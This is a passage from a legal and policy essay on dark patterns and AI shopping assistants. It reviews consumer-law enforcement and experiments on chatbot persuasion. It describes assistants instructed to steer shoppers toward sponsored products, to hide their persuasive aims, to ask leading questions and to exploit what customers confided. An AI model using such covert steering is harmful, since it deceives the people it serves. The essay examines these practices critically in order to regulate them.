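Most people in the aggressive group still refused, so a trader could argue that the typical consumer wasn't affected. But a court could instead consider only those who accepted. About 11 in 100 people took the plan when they had a plain choice, compared with 42 in 100 under aggressive pressure. About 31 of those 42, or nearly three quarters, would therefore probably have turned it down on the plain screen. For the mild version, the share is a little over half.

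The price did not significantly affect whether people accepted the plan. They were about as likely to accept it at $8.99 a month as at $2.99, and when the researchers raised the higher price to $38.99 in a second experiment, the result was much the same. This counts against the view that consumers become careful when enough money is at stake.

Aggressive dark patterns also made people angry, and more of them abandoned the survey. Mild ones more than doubled acceptance without causing this backlash. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has good reason to prefer mild dark patterns, and an authority that waits for complaints will tend to miss them.

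Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild patterns than well-educated ones, but education made much less difference with the aggressive patterns. Later research has not settled who is most at risk. Some studies have found no link between people's education, age or employment and their ability to recognise a dark pattern, though people who recognise one may still fail to resist it.

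The second experiment compared individual techniques. Hiding the price in small print, asking a trick question and making it hard to refuse worked best. Using loaded wording and telling people that others had accepted the offer worked moderately well, while telling people to act now had no effect. The last result suggests that some techniques on regulators' lists of dark patterns may not change what people buy.

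The purchases were hypothetical, and some participants may have clicked "Accept" just to finish the survey. Shoppers at a checkout are in a similar hurry, but they may be more careful with their own money. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a later experiment in which Strahilevitz and other colleagues tested whether people can protect themselves if they try. Participants told to choose the most private settings on a video website often failed when it used dark patterns. Repeated requests were effective on their own, which is relevant to AI assistants because they can ask again in different words each night.

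### Pressure on children and a cancel button in Europe

European authorities have also acted against the same two companies, but the sums were much smaller. In May 2024 the Dutch consumer authority, the ACM, fined Epic 1.125 million euros over Fortnite's shop. Phrases such as "Get it now" and "Buy now" urged children to buy. Annex I of the UCPD bans this, so the ACM could rely on the wording alone.

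The other half of the fine concerned the shop's countdown timers. Some items stayed on sale after their timer had run out, and the ACM considered that the short deadlines exploited children's vulnerability. Here it had to assess the design and its likely effect on children. Epic disagreed with the decision and said it would appeal.

Consumer groups complained about the number of pages in Amazon's process for cancelling Prime, and the case went to the Consumer Protection Cooperation Network, through which the EU's national consumer authorities and the European Commission act together against practices that affect several countries. In July 2022 Amazon committed to let customers in the EU cancel in two clicks through a prominent button. It paid no fine, but Europeans got the simpler process about nine months before Americans did. The FTC later used this against Amazon, because the change in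 Europe made it hard for the company to argue that it needed six clicks in the US.

The network also searches for problems across whole markets. In a sweep whose results the Commission published in January 2023, authorities checked 399 online shops for three kinds of dark pattern and found at least one on 148 sites, or 37%. Fake countdown timers appeared on 42 sites, 54 steered people towards particular choices and 70 hid important information. A sweep doesn't establish that every flagged shop broke the law, but it takes little effort because an inspector can open a page and see what every other visitor sees.

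### The 2024 Fitness Check

In October 2024 the Commission published its Fitness Check of EU consumer law, a review of whether the UCPD and two other directives still worked in digital markets. It estimated that unfair practices and other problems online cost consumers at least 7.9 billion euros a year. Complying with the three directives cost businesses no more than 737 million euros a year.

Comparing the two figures makes the case for stricter rules look stronger than it is. The 7.9 billion euros is harm that continues despite the existing law, so it doesn't show how much harm that law prevents or how much a new one would. But the estimate may also be too low, because it depends on people noticing their losses, and Amazon's unaware subscribers would not have reported theirs.

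The Commission concluded that the directives were still necessary but only partly effective, because authorities enforced them too little and companies were unsure what they required. In the Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on the 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2026), the EU's member states accepted that there were gaps, including in enforcement, but asked the Commission to avoid "undue new bureaucracy". The proposed DFA's list of banned dark patterns partly responds to these findings.

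### Direct fines in the United Kingdom

British authorities used to need a court to find that a trader had broken consumer law. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has let the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decide this itself and impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

The CMA opened its first eight cases under these powers in November 2025. They concerned the ticket sellers StubHub and viagogo, the AA and BSM driving schools, the gym chain Gold's Gym and the retailers Wayfair, Appliances Direct and Marks Electrical. The CMA suspected some of the firms of adding compulsory fees late in the purchase. It was also investigating whether Wayfair's time-limited sales ended when the company said they would, and whether the two electrical retailers had signed customers up for optional extras automatically. It also wrote to 100 other businesses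 about their pricing and sales tactics.

Opening a case does not establish that a firm broke the law, but the CMA's choice of cases is informative. It began with practices that an official can check by going through a checkout and noting when each charge appears. Selling in private chats would have been much harder to check.

### From a fixed screen to a private conversation

The law firm Proskauer observes in its *FTC Focus* that after the Amazon settlement, a company's compliance can depend on its on-screen flow, "captured and auditable over time". The FTC could use a few dozen screenshots to describe what millions of shoppers had seen. A screenshot of Mara's chat shows only what she saw, and the next customer's chat may be quite different.

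If a customer confirms a purchase on a payment page that is the same for everyone, an authority can check the price, the renewal notice and the cancel button there in the usual way. If the whole sale takes place in the chat, even a simple rule that the assistant must mention the renewal before taking payment becomes harder to check, because the assistant might follow it with one customer and not with another. To find out how often the assistant got the order wrong, an authority would need many conversations, and getting them depends partly on what the company can be made to provide.

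Reading a sample helps only if the problem is fairly common. Suppose the assistant fails to mention the renewal in one sale out of 50. An investigator who reads 200 randomly chosen sales would expect to find about four examples and have less than a 2% chance of finding none. If it happens in one sale out of 1,000, the same investigator would find nothing about four times out of five, even though a retailer with a million sales would have misled 1,000 people.

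Counting what customers do is easier, because it doesn't depend on their having read the same words. Suppose the retailer tries two versions of its assistant on 10,000 customers each:

| Version | Subscribe | Say later they did not know it would renew | Understood and subscribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| New | 500 | 180 | 320 |

The new version sells 200 more subscriptions, but 150 of them go to people who did not understand what they were buying. This is the same kind of evidence as Amazon's tests combined with its surveys, and nobody has to read any conversations to produce it. It shows that something in the new version misleads people, but the authority would still have to look for the messages responsible, because it needs to identify an unfair practice as well as its effect.

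Luguri and Strahilevitz's results suggest that the retailer should not be reassured by a lack of complaints. An assistant that learns which mild pressure works on each customer could greatly increase sales without making anyone angry enough to complain to a regulator.

It is hardest to apply these cases to AI systems that persuade when it comes to showing that someone deliberately chose the design. Someone at Amazon wrote the words on the orange button, and executives kept them after reading about their effect, whereas nobody at the retailer chose the sentence that brought up Mara's bad nights. But somebody chose to release the new version, and if that person had seen the figures in the table, the decision would look much like Amazon's reversal of its clearer pages in 2020. If the system continuously adjusts itself to whatever sells best, there may be no old version to compare and no meeting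 where anyone discussed the change, though the retailer would still have chosen what the system should maximise.

Without an incriminating memo, the retailer could still be liable under the UCPD or Section 5, but it might avoid a civil penalty in a ROSCA case.

An order would also be harder to write. A court could tell Amazon to put the word "renews" on a page and check the next day whether it had. Banning the sentence that persuaded Mara would achieve little if the assistant can produce a hundred others with the same effect. The order would have to describe behaviour. It might require the assistant to state the price and the renewal before taking payment, and forbid it to repeat an offer the customer has refused. Someone would then have to keep testing the assistant, because a model update could bring the old behaviour back even if the retailer's own code stayed the same.

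## What experiments show about AI persuasion

Amazon could show two versions of a page to similar shoppers and count the sign-ups. Researchers have begun to test conversations the same way. Most of their experiments concern political opinions, but a few measure what people choose or pay for, which a court would want to know in Mara's case.

### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

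| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

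The last column gives the percentage of books people named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no promotion were scored as zero. Only 22% of those who used the unlabelled persuasive chatbot noticed any bias.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference until the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade. About 34 more shoppers in 100 then chose a sponsored book than when the descriptions were neutral. Without persuasion, more than half of the 61 in 100 who chose one would probably have chosen something else. As with the dark patterns that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested, the effect looks much larger if a court considers only the people who bought.

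The chatbots rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books, raised doubts about the others or described the others flatly. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the conversation contained more doubts and flat descriptions, but this is only a correlation because the models picked their own techniques. An authority that read only what the assistant wrote about Mara's subscription could miss this kind of steering. It would also need to see whether the assistant mentioned a cheaper product and, if so, how it described it.

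After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. That inference seems too strong, because most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue whose books cost $7.40 on average. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and barely changed in the search group. Roughly one in seven people in the persuasion groups who had kept their book gave it up, which suggests that the sponsorship was material to some of them.

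Participants had to choose a book and didn't spend their own money, so the experiment shows that a chatbot can change which product people pick, but not that it can sell a subscription to someone who would otherwise buy nothing. The sponsored books were chosen at random, though, and a retailer that promoted products its customers were likely to want might persuade more of them.

An earlier experiment with 179 people, reported in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), also found that advertising in a chatbot's answers is easy to miss. About half of the participants who had a disclosure on their screen noticed no advertisements. Without the disclosure, participants rated answers containing advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without them.

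An assistant can also steer customers through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a test with 40 simulated shopping tasks. A shopping agent picked the sponsored product in 40% of them after a neutral question and in 70% after a question targeted to favour that product. The targeted question led to a worse choice in 12 tasks and a better one in none. A review of 20 of these exchanges rated every recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answers, though none of the exchanges covered the relevant trade-off. Real shoppers might volunteer what the agent didn't ask about, so the test shows only that this kind of steering is possible and hard to detect from a transcript.

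Customers who suspect that an assistant is steering them have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts that most of 23 models, when gently nudged, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price. It then tests short prompts that a user can add, such as a request for a table. The best prompt cut the rate of sponsored recommendations 47-fold across ten open-source models and to zero on two OpenAI models. But few people would think to add such a prompt late at night with an assistant they trust.

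### Trying to sell a sleep supplement

One experiment was unusually similar to Mara's purchase. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the health part, participants chose a topic such as sleep and compared two invented supplements. For sleep, one tablet worked quickly but left 30% of users groggy, while the other was slower and gentler. The chatbot argued for one supplement, while a control group read one-sided reviews on cards instead. Everyone could then give up part of a bonus payment for a few days' trial.

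Across the health topics, the chatbot was not significantly better than the cards at getting people to pay. It did much better in the finance part, where participants divided an imaginary sum between two funds and could then stake a small bonus on their strategy.

The retailer could cite the health result, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The control group read persuasive reviews, so the experiment tested whether the chatbot was more persuasive than written reviews, not whether it was persuasive at all. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive on health than on other subjects, and the researchers suspect that its built-in safeguards held it back. A retailer could build a more persuasive chatbot than the one tested.

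The same experiments give authorities a reason not to judge an assistant by its tone. When instructed to use tactics such as fear and guilt, the model used at least one such tactic in 30.3% of its replies on public policy, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions often had similar effects, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, reached a similar result with 1,035 people who asked a chatbot for everyday advice. Some chatbots had hidden aims, such as promoting risky investments or paid mental health apps. The researchers ran the conversations through existing tools for detecting manipulation, and nearly all the scores were unrelated to how much people's beliefs had changed. Such a tool might help an authority find suspicious messages among a million chats, but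 the authority would still need separate evidence that the messages affected decisions.

### Does personal data make a chatbot more persuasive?

Mara complains mostly about how the retailer used what she confided. In 2025, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West published an experiment in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. The results seemed to show how powerful personal information could be. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information about its opponent, and its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. These appear to be the same result in two forms, since raising even odds by 81% gives a probability of about 64%.

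*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, which found only a small benefit. In these experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers measured opinions on a 100-point scale and compared several ways of making the models more persuasive.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion |
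|---|---|
| Personal data about the user | 0.43 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 points |
| For open-source models, a second model that picks the most persuasive draft reply | 2.32 points |
| A version of GPT-4o with newer training from OpenAI | 3.50 points |

The gains come from separate comparisons and can't simply be added together, but personal data clearly mattered least. None of the three personalisation methods tested added more than one point.

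The more effective changes tended to make the models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause, because instructing a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. If the same holds for selling, a retailer that trains its assistant to increase sales may get more false product claims without asking for them.

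The two results conflict less than they appear to. The 81% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4. Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by comparing models with and without it. The 81% figure is also much less precise, because it comes from an experiment with 900 people split into several groups.

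The kind of data may matter too. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points to the view that personality traits or moral values are more useful for persuasion than age or gender. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) suggests that results vary with the type of decision and the contents of the profile. A simpler possibility is that these experiments measure only the benefit of knowing something about the person before the conversation starts, since a chatbot without a profile can still adapt to what the person types. In the book experiment, the chatbots often tailored their pitch for sponsored titles to the shopper, and this tailoring was associated with more sponsored choices.

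Work from 2026 hasn't settled whether personalised appeals persuade better than generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first, and appeals tailored to a different kind of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones in both. In November, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still described the evidence as divided.

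Mara's assistant had also talked to her for three weeks. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed mainly because they kept using it, not because of personalisation. Personalisation did affect their attitudes to sharing information and seeking advice. The chatbots weren't selling anything, but the result suggests that habit may have made Mara less wary as much as the retailer's records did.

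None of these experiments tested the act at the centre of her complaint, which is bringing up, just as a customer hesitates, something the customer had shared in confidence. An average effect of 0.43 points across hundreds of political issues is weak evidence of the effect of that one sentence.

### From political opinions to purchases

Political experiments are the largest and most careful studies of AI persuasion, so lawyers on both sides will want to use them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, talking to a chatbot moved opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a persuasive text by the same model. About two fifths of the conversation's effect remained after a month, though in a sale the effect only needs to last until the customer pays.

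Inferring what people will do from their opinions is risky. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions and give money to the organisations behind them. Compared with a neutral chat, persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. However, the chatbots that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Arguing with facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures.

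One study compared only 15 versions of the chatbot and the other only eight, too few to rule out a moderate link between opinions and actions. Still, the small benefit of personal data in opinion studies could be larger or smaller for buying decisions.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), professional canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI did better by a further 5.9. AI was also better at raising money for charity, which is closer to a purchase than a change in attitude is. But a small donation or a signature is a much smaller commitment than paying 40 euros a month, and people may resist harder when they have more to lose.

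Nearly all these experiments also paid people to sit through a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever it was relevant. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive chat that another group had at the end. On a yes-or-no vote, the researchers estimate a change of about one percentage point in the first group and 21 in the second.

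Part of the reason is that 40% of users in the stealth group never encountered the argument, because they rarely discussed anything related to it. Those who did usually read a sentence or two in an answer about something else. The estimated effect on them was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

The result is reassuring about a general assistant that occasionally inserts a sponsored remark, but less so about a shop's assistant. Customers open a shop's assistant to talk about products, so the retailer never has to wait for a chance to mention them. Mara, for example, had raised the subject of sleep herself.

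Velez and colleagues also found that users in the stealth group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They trusted it and used it as much as others did during the study, but were slightly less willing to keep using it afterwards. A retailer might lose some customers this way, but could easily decide that the extra sales are worth the loss.

### Can an informed consumer discount a seller's interest?

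Disclosure rules assume that people who know about a seller's interest will take that interest into account. Experiments give this assumption some support, but only when people learn the AI system's goal.

Telling people that a message comes from AI makes almost no difference to how persuasive it is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read messages about public policy that were labelled as written by an AI model, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, yet the messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups.

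Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label in live conversations during the week before the AI Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI began to apply. Their 1,500 participants in the UK talked to the same persuasive chatbot under three conditions:

- Without any disclosure, opinions moved by 12.6 points out of 100.
- With a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, they moved by 13.1 points.
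- With the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, they moved by 6.3 points.

Of the participants who saw the label alone, 97.8% remembered it. It failed because it told them nothing new; nearly everyone in the unlabelled group also knew they were talking to a chatbot. Under the average consumer standard, a trader therefore can't blame the result on careless readers, because attentive people understood the label and were still persuaded.

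Revealing the instructions halved the effect but didn't remove it. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure reduced the effect. Few retailers would volunteer such a frank disclosure, and people might also start to ignore these notices once they saw them every day.

For shopping, the closest evidence comes from the labelled version of the book chatbot. Shoppers who saw its warning and "Sponsored" labels chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. With groups of about 400, the true difference could plausibly range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. The labelled group also took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes this comparison less reliable than the others. Labels may still help, but even a 12-point fall would leave about half of the shoppers choosing a sponsored book.

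A "Sponsored" label identifies a product but doesn't reveal that the assistant will find fault with the alternatives, and people who don't know this can hardly correct for it. The retailer might do better with "The supplier pays us if you subscribe, and this assistant has instructions to recommend it." None of these experiments tested that wording on people who were about to spend money.

Warnings about flattery seem to have a similar weakness. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Explicit warnings made the chatbot seem less objective, but participants felt just as understood by it, and the warnings had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. Mara could know that a shop's assistant flatters its customers and still be more inclined to buy after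 a compliment.

A court can therefore reasonably expect the average consumer to know that a shop wants to sell things. It has much less reason to assume that this knowledge cancels the AI assistant's influence, particularly if the assistant's instructions are secret.

### Can anyone identify vulnerable people in advance?

The rules on vulnerable groups work best if a recognisable trait makes some people easier to influence. Researchers have had little success finding such a trait. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model's political slant influenced people about equally whether or not they trusted such models, knew them well or followed a wide range of news. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a training exercise made people harder to persuade, but neither their measured knowledge of AI nor their trust in it predicted who was persuaded.

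Shen and colleagues gave four language models each participant's conversation and starting belief, and asked them to predict how far the belief would move. The most accurate model was off by about 14 points out of 100 on average, and adding the participant's demographic details and personality scores didn't meaningfully improve its predictions. These profiles were not much help in finding susceptible people, though a statistical model built for the purpose might do better.

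These findings don't show that everyone is equally vulnerable. An experiment needs about four times as many people to detect a difference in effect between two halves of its sample as to detect an overall effect of the same size. In Velez and colleagues' study, the estimated effect of stealth persuasion was nearly three times as large among people who trusted the chatbot as among those who didn't, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

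Experimenters have also mostly tested traits such as trust and familiarity with AI, which are not the grounds of vulnerability in the UCPD. They mostly recruit paid online participants and, for good ethical reasons, don't try to sell things to people in a crisis. An authority trying to show that chronic insomnia makes people more receptive to a promise of sleep would find almost no evidence either way in these experiments. Some traits clearly can matter, since less educated people were more susceptible to mild dark patterns on fixed screens.

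Circumstances seem to predict the effects of AI persuasion better than general traits do. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues measured different effects in finance and health, and participants in India often responded differently from those in the UK and the US. An authority shouldn't assume that a test on American investors will reliably predict effects on French people with insomnia.

In the petition experiments, persuasion mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it. People may therefore be easiest to push into acting when they already want what the persuader is offering. If that also applies to shopping, a customer who badly wants to sleep better is a promising target, whatever her age, education or trust in AI. An authority listing vulnerable groups would probably miss many such customers,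 but the retailer could recognise them from what they had just typed.

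## Whose perspective counts when a message is written for one person

A retailer that can recognise receptive customers from what they type can also write each of them a different message. The average-consumer and reasonable-consumer standards suit a label that thousands of shoppers read, but only Mara received the message about her bad nights. A judge who asks how the average consumer would have reacted to it has to imagine the reactions of people who never saw it and would have received a different message from the assistant.

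### One wrong answer to one customer

EU law can apply to a message that only one person received. The main authority is the Court of Justice's *UPC Magyarország* (2015). In April 2010 a Mr Szabó wanted to leave the cable company UPC on the last day he had paid for. His bill didn't give the date, so he asked. UPC told him 10 February 2011, which was a month too late. He cancelled as of that date, and UPC then demanded 5,243 forints, roughly 20 euros, for the extra time. He complained that he had paid two providers for the same period.

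The consumer inspectorate fined UPC 25,000 forints, but a Budapest court cancelled the fine. UPC had written a 2 instead of a 1 for the month, and the court thought that one slip affecting one client could not be a "practice".

The Court of Justice disagreed, against the opinion of its advocate general, as Lexgo's *ECJ further extends scope of Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* notes. The UCPD sets no minimum number of consumers or incidents. If courts added one, nobody could be sure when the law applied, and a consumer would have to prove that the trader had harmed other people too, which is extremely difficult. When setting the penalty, a national authority can still consider how often the trader used the practice, whether it was deliberate and how much harm it caused.

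Mara therefore doesn't have to find other customers who received the same message, and it doesn't matter that she lost only 40 euros a month. But the ruling leaves open whose perspective counts. The Court applied Article 6, which refers to the average consumer, and the choice of consumer made no difference in that case because a wrong date misleads careful and careless people alike. It could matter in Mara's case, because the reminder of her bad nights may work on her and have no effect on most other people.

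### Can a targeted group have one member?

Mara's lawyer could argue under the targeted-group test that she is a group of one, because the assistant aimed at her alone. In *UPC Magyarország*, the Court refused to read a minimum number of consumers into a directive that doesn't state one, which gives this argument some support. Rejecting the argument would also let a retailer gain by targeting people more precisely. If it sent one advertisement to 10,000 poor sleepers, it would have to answer for the effect on poor sleepers, but if it wrote to each of them separately, a court would consider only the effect on the average consumer.

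The retailer would point to the wording, which refers to "a particular group of consumers" and its "average member". If Mara were the whole group, she would also be its average member, so the test would become whether the message misled Mara herself. Sellers would then be liable for mistakes that nobody could expect. Suppose the assistant writes that the subscription works with any phone, and one customer takes this to mean that a phone is included. If he counted as the whole group, the message would have misled its average member.

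*UPC Magyarország* doesn't settle the matter, because the Court was deciding what counts as a practice, not what counts as a group. A sensible compromise would be to define the group by the characteristics the trader used to select or word the message. Mara's group would be people who have told the retailer that they sleep badly and worry about money. The court would imagine someone with those troubles who takes ordinary care, and ignore anything else peculiar to Mara, so the man who expected a free phone would still lose. It wouldn't matter whether the retailer had one such customer or 5,000, because judges can construct this imagined person without a survey, just as they construct the average consumer.

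### How the choice of group decides the case

Suppose 100,000 people use the assistant and 5% of them sleep badly. The assistant tells everyone that most people feel better within a week. The claim misleads 40% of the poor sleepers and nobody else, which is 2,000 people, or 2% of all users. Suppose also that 1,000 of the poor sleepers worry about money, and that the claim misleads 600 of them.

| Whose reaction the court considers | People | Misled | Share |
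|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Users who sleep badly | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| Users who sleep badly and worry about money | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Mara alone | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The claim and the harm are the same in every row, but the outcome could differ. At 2%, an EU judge would probably find that the typical consumer understood the claim, and the FTC would struggle to call the consumers who were misled a significant minority. At 40%, the FTC would have a strong case if the retailer had targeted poor sleepers. An EU judge who takes "typical" literally might still hesitate, because most poor sleepers weren't misled. At 60%, even that judge would have to find for the consumers.

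Both sides could exploit this. A consumer organisation could keep adding characteristics until only the people who fell for the claim remain, and the rate would be 100% whatever the claim was. The retailer could open its assistant to another 100,000 customers who sleep well. The overall rate would fall to 1%, although the same 2,000 people would still be wrong about the product. A court should therefore define the group before it looks at who misunderstood. The characteristics that the retailer's system used are suitable because they don't depend on the result.

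The problem gets worse if the assistant makes a different claim for each weakness. Suppose 100,000 users fall into 20 groups of 5,000, each with a different weakness, such as bad sleep, back pain or debt, and each group's claim misleads 40% of its members. Each claim then misleads only 2% of all users, and a court that considered the claims one at a time might accept them all. Together the claims would have misled 40,000 users.

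The general clause refers to the average consumer whom a practice "reaches or to whom it is addressed", so people who never received the claim about back pain arguably don't belong in the calculation. The rate for each claim would then be 40% again. But a judge could also read those words as describing an ordinary person who happens to receive the message but has no back pain and little interest in a cure for it.

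### The digital vulnerability argument

Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, want the law to spend less effort on deciding who is vulnerable. They argue that digital selling can make almost any consumer vulnerable, and that the law should concentrate on what sellers do with that power. Their article draws partly on a report commissioned by BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations. The argument can be set out in six steps:

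1. People are vulnerable to the extent that they can't prevent things that would damage what matters to them. Vulnerability therefore depends on other people's power over them as well as on their own characteristics.
2. Everyone has weaknesses that someone could exploit. Some are part of being human, such as the need for health and company, and others come from a situation, such as a bad week at work. Helberger and colleagues call these potential weaknesses dispositional vulnerabilities. They become occurrent when something actually triggers them.
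3. Online sellers control the setting in which people choose. They can record how customers react, change the setting at any time and adapt it to individuals, so they can keep experimenting until they find what works.
4. This power grows as the relationship continues. The seller learns more, the customer finds it harder to leave, and trust builds up. A service can discover what makes people trust it without becoming any more trustworthy.
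5. Consumers have little control over the data that makes this possible.
6. Nearly all consumers in digital markets are therefore dispositionally vulnerable. Article 5(3) of the UCPD, which treats vulnerability as an exception for certain groups, is the wrong place to deal with it.

Helberger and colleagues accept that people differ in how easily sellers can influence them, and that nobody is influenced all the time. They consider it unfair for a seller to target a customer's vulnerability to change what the customer does, but not simply to have a vulnerable customer.

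One of their examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players collect creatures. Some hatch from virtual eggs, using incubators that the company sells. The company can change which creatures the eggs contain, see how this affects incubator sales, and then run a short event with popular creatures and a discount. This can work on players who aren't ill, young or credulous. Health apps, another example, are closer to Mara's case. People tell such an app about their habits because it promises to help them, and the company can use the same information to sell them things.

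The first two steps are hard to dispute, and Amazon's tests of its Prime pages support the third. The weakest part is the fourth step's claim that knowing more about customers makes them easier to influence. The experiments on AI persuasion give that claim little support, although it may still be true of things people share in confidence, as Mara did. The Pokémon Go example shows what a company can do, but not how many players bought something they otherwise wouldn't have.

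A weaker version of the argument doesn't depend on the claim about personal data. A seller can try many messages on everyone and keep those that sell, without understanding any individual. Amazon chose its orange button this way.

### If everyone is vulnerable

The most common objection is that a category covering everyone no longer singles out the people who most need protection. Goanta writes in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability* that "if anyone is vulnerable online, that means nobody is vulnerable". Children, people with addictions and people with few digital skills will always need special rules, and Goanta fears that a focus on individual weaknesses will displace those rules. Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026), in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, a report for the think tank CERRE, also warn that calling all consumers vulnerable would make the concept legally irrelevant.

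This is a good objection to calling everybody a "vulnerable consumer", because the vulnerable consumer would become the new average consumer and lawyers would need another term for a child or a person with dementia. It is a weaker objection to protecting everyone against certain practices. Any pedestrian can be hit by a car, so towns have a general speed limit, and many have a lower one near schools. Consumer law could similarly forbid sellers to exploit what anyone tells them in confidence and still have stricter rules for children.

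Goanta also criticizes the idea of a law that would adapt its protection to each individual. Judges have long adjusted general rules to particular cases, a practice Goanta traces to the role of good faith in Roman law, but this makes the law less predictable. Courts already apply the average consumer standard inconsistently, and Goanta expects lower courts across the EU to diverge further if they have to assess each person's vulnerability. Goanta also thinks the emphasis on technology distracts from ordinary dishonesty, such as influencers hiding that a company is paying them.

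The most serious criticism is about accuracy. Goanta considers profiling too unreliable to justify different legal consequences for different people. Even a system that sounds accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags, and a law that relied on such a system would often protect the wrong people. Suppose a system recognises 90% of vulnerable customers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 100,000 customers, of whom 5,000 are vulnerable, it would flag 4,500 people correctly and 9,500 by mistake, so only 32% of those flagged would be vulnerable.

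But no one had to predict Mara's troubles, because she told the assistant about them. The accuracy problem is a reason not to require sellers to calculate each customer's weaknesses, but it doesn't excuse a seller that uses what a customer has already revealed.

Traders also have a legitimate interest in knowing the rules before they sell. If the lawfulness of a message depended on each reader's state of mind, the retailer couldn't check its assistant in advance. But the retailer chose to send everyone different messages, so it can't reasonably expect a single approval to cover them all. It could more easily comply with a rule about its own conduct, such as a ban on using a customer's private worries to overcome her hesitation. So the need for predictability is a better argument against individual benchmarks than against regulating the practice.

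CIPL also warns that broad rules on vulnerability could conflict with data minimisation, so the retailer's duties should not depend on facts it doesn't have and has no other reason to collect.

### Redefining, clarifying or keeping the average consumer

Before the Commission published the proposed DFA, organisations disagreed about whether it should change the average consumer standard. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) calls for a new definition that reflects all consumers' potential vulnerability online and can evolve over time. BEUC repeated the call in a shorter checklist, also titled *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In *Compass Banca*, the Court of Justice accepted that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, a ruling BEUC regards as helpful but insufficient.

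BEUC points out that other EU laws already recognise temporary vulnerability. The preamble to the regulation on political advertising, for example, mentions advertisements shown at moments when people are sensitive to a certain message. A sleep subscription offered at one in the morning would be a commercial equivalent.

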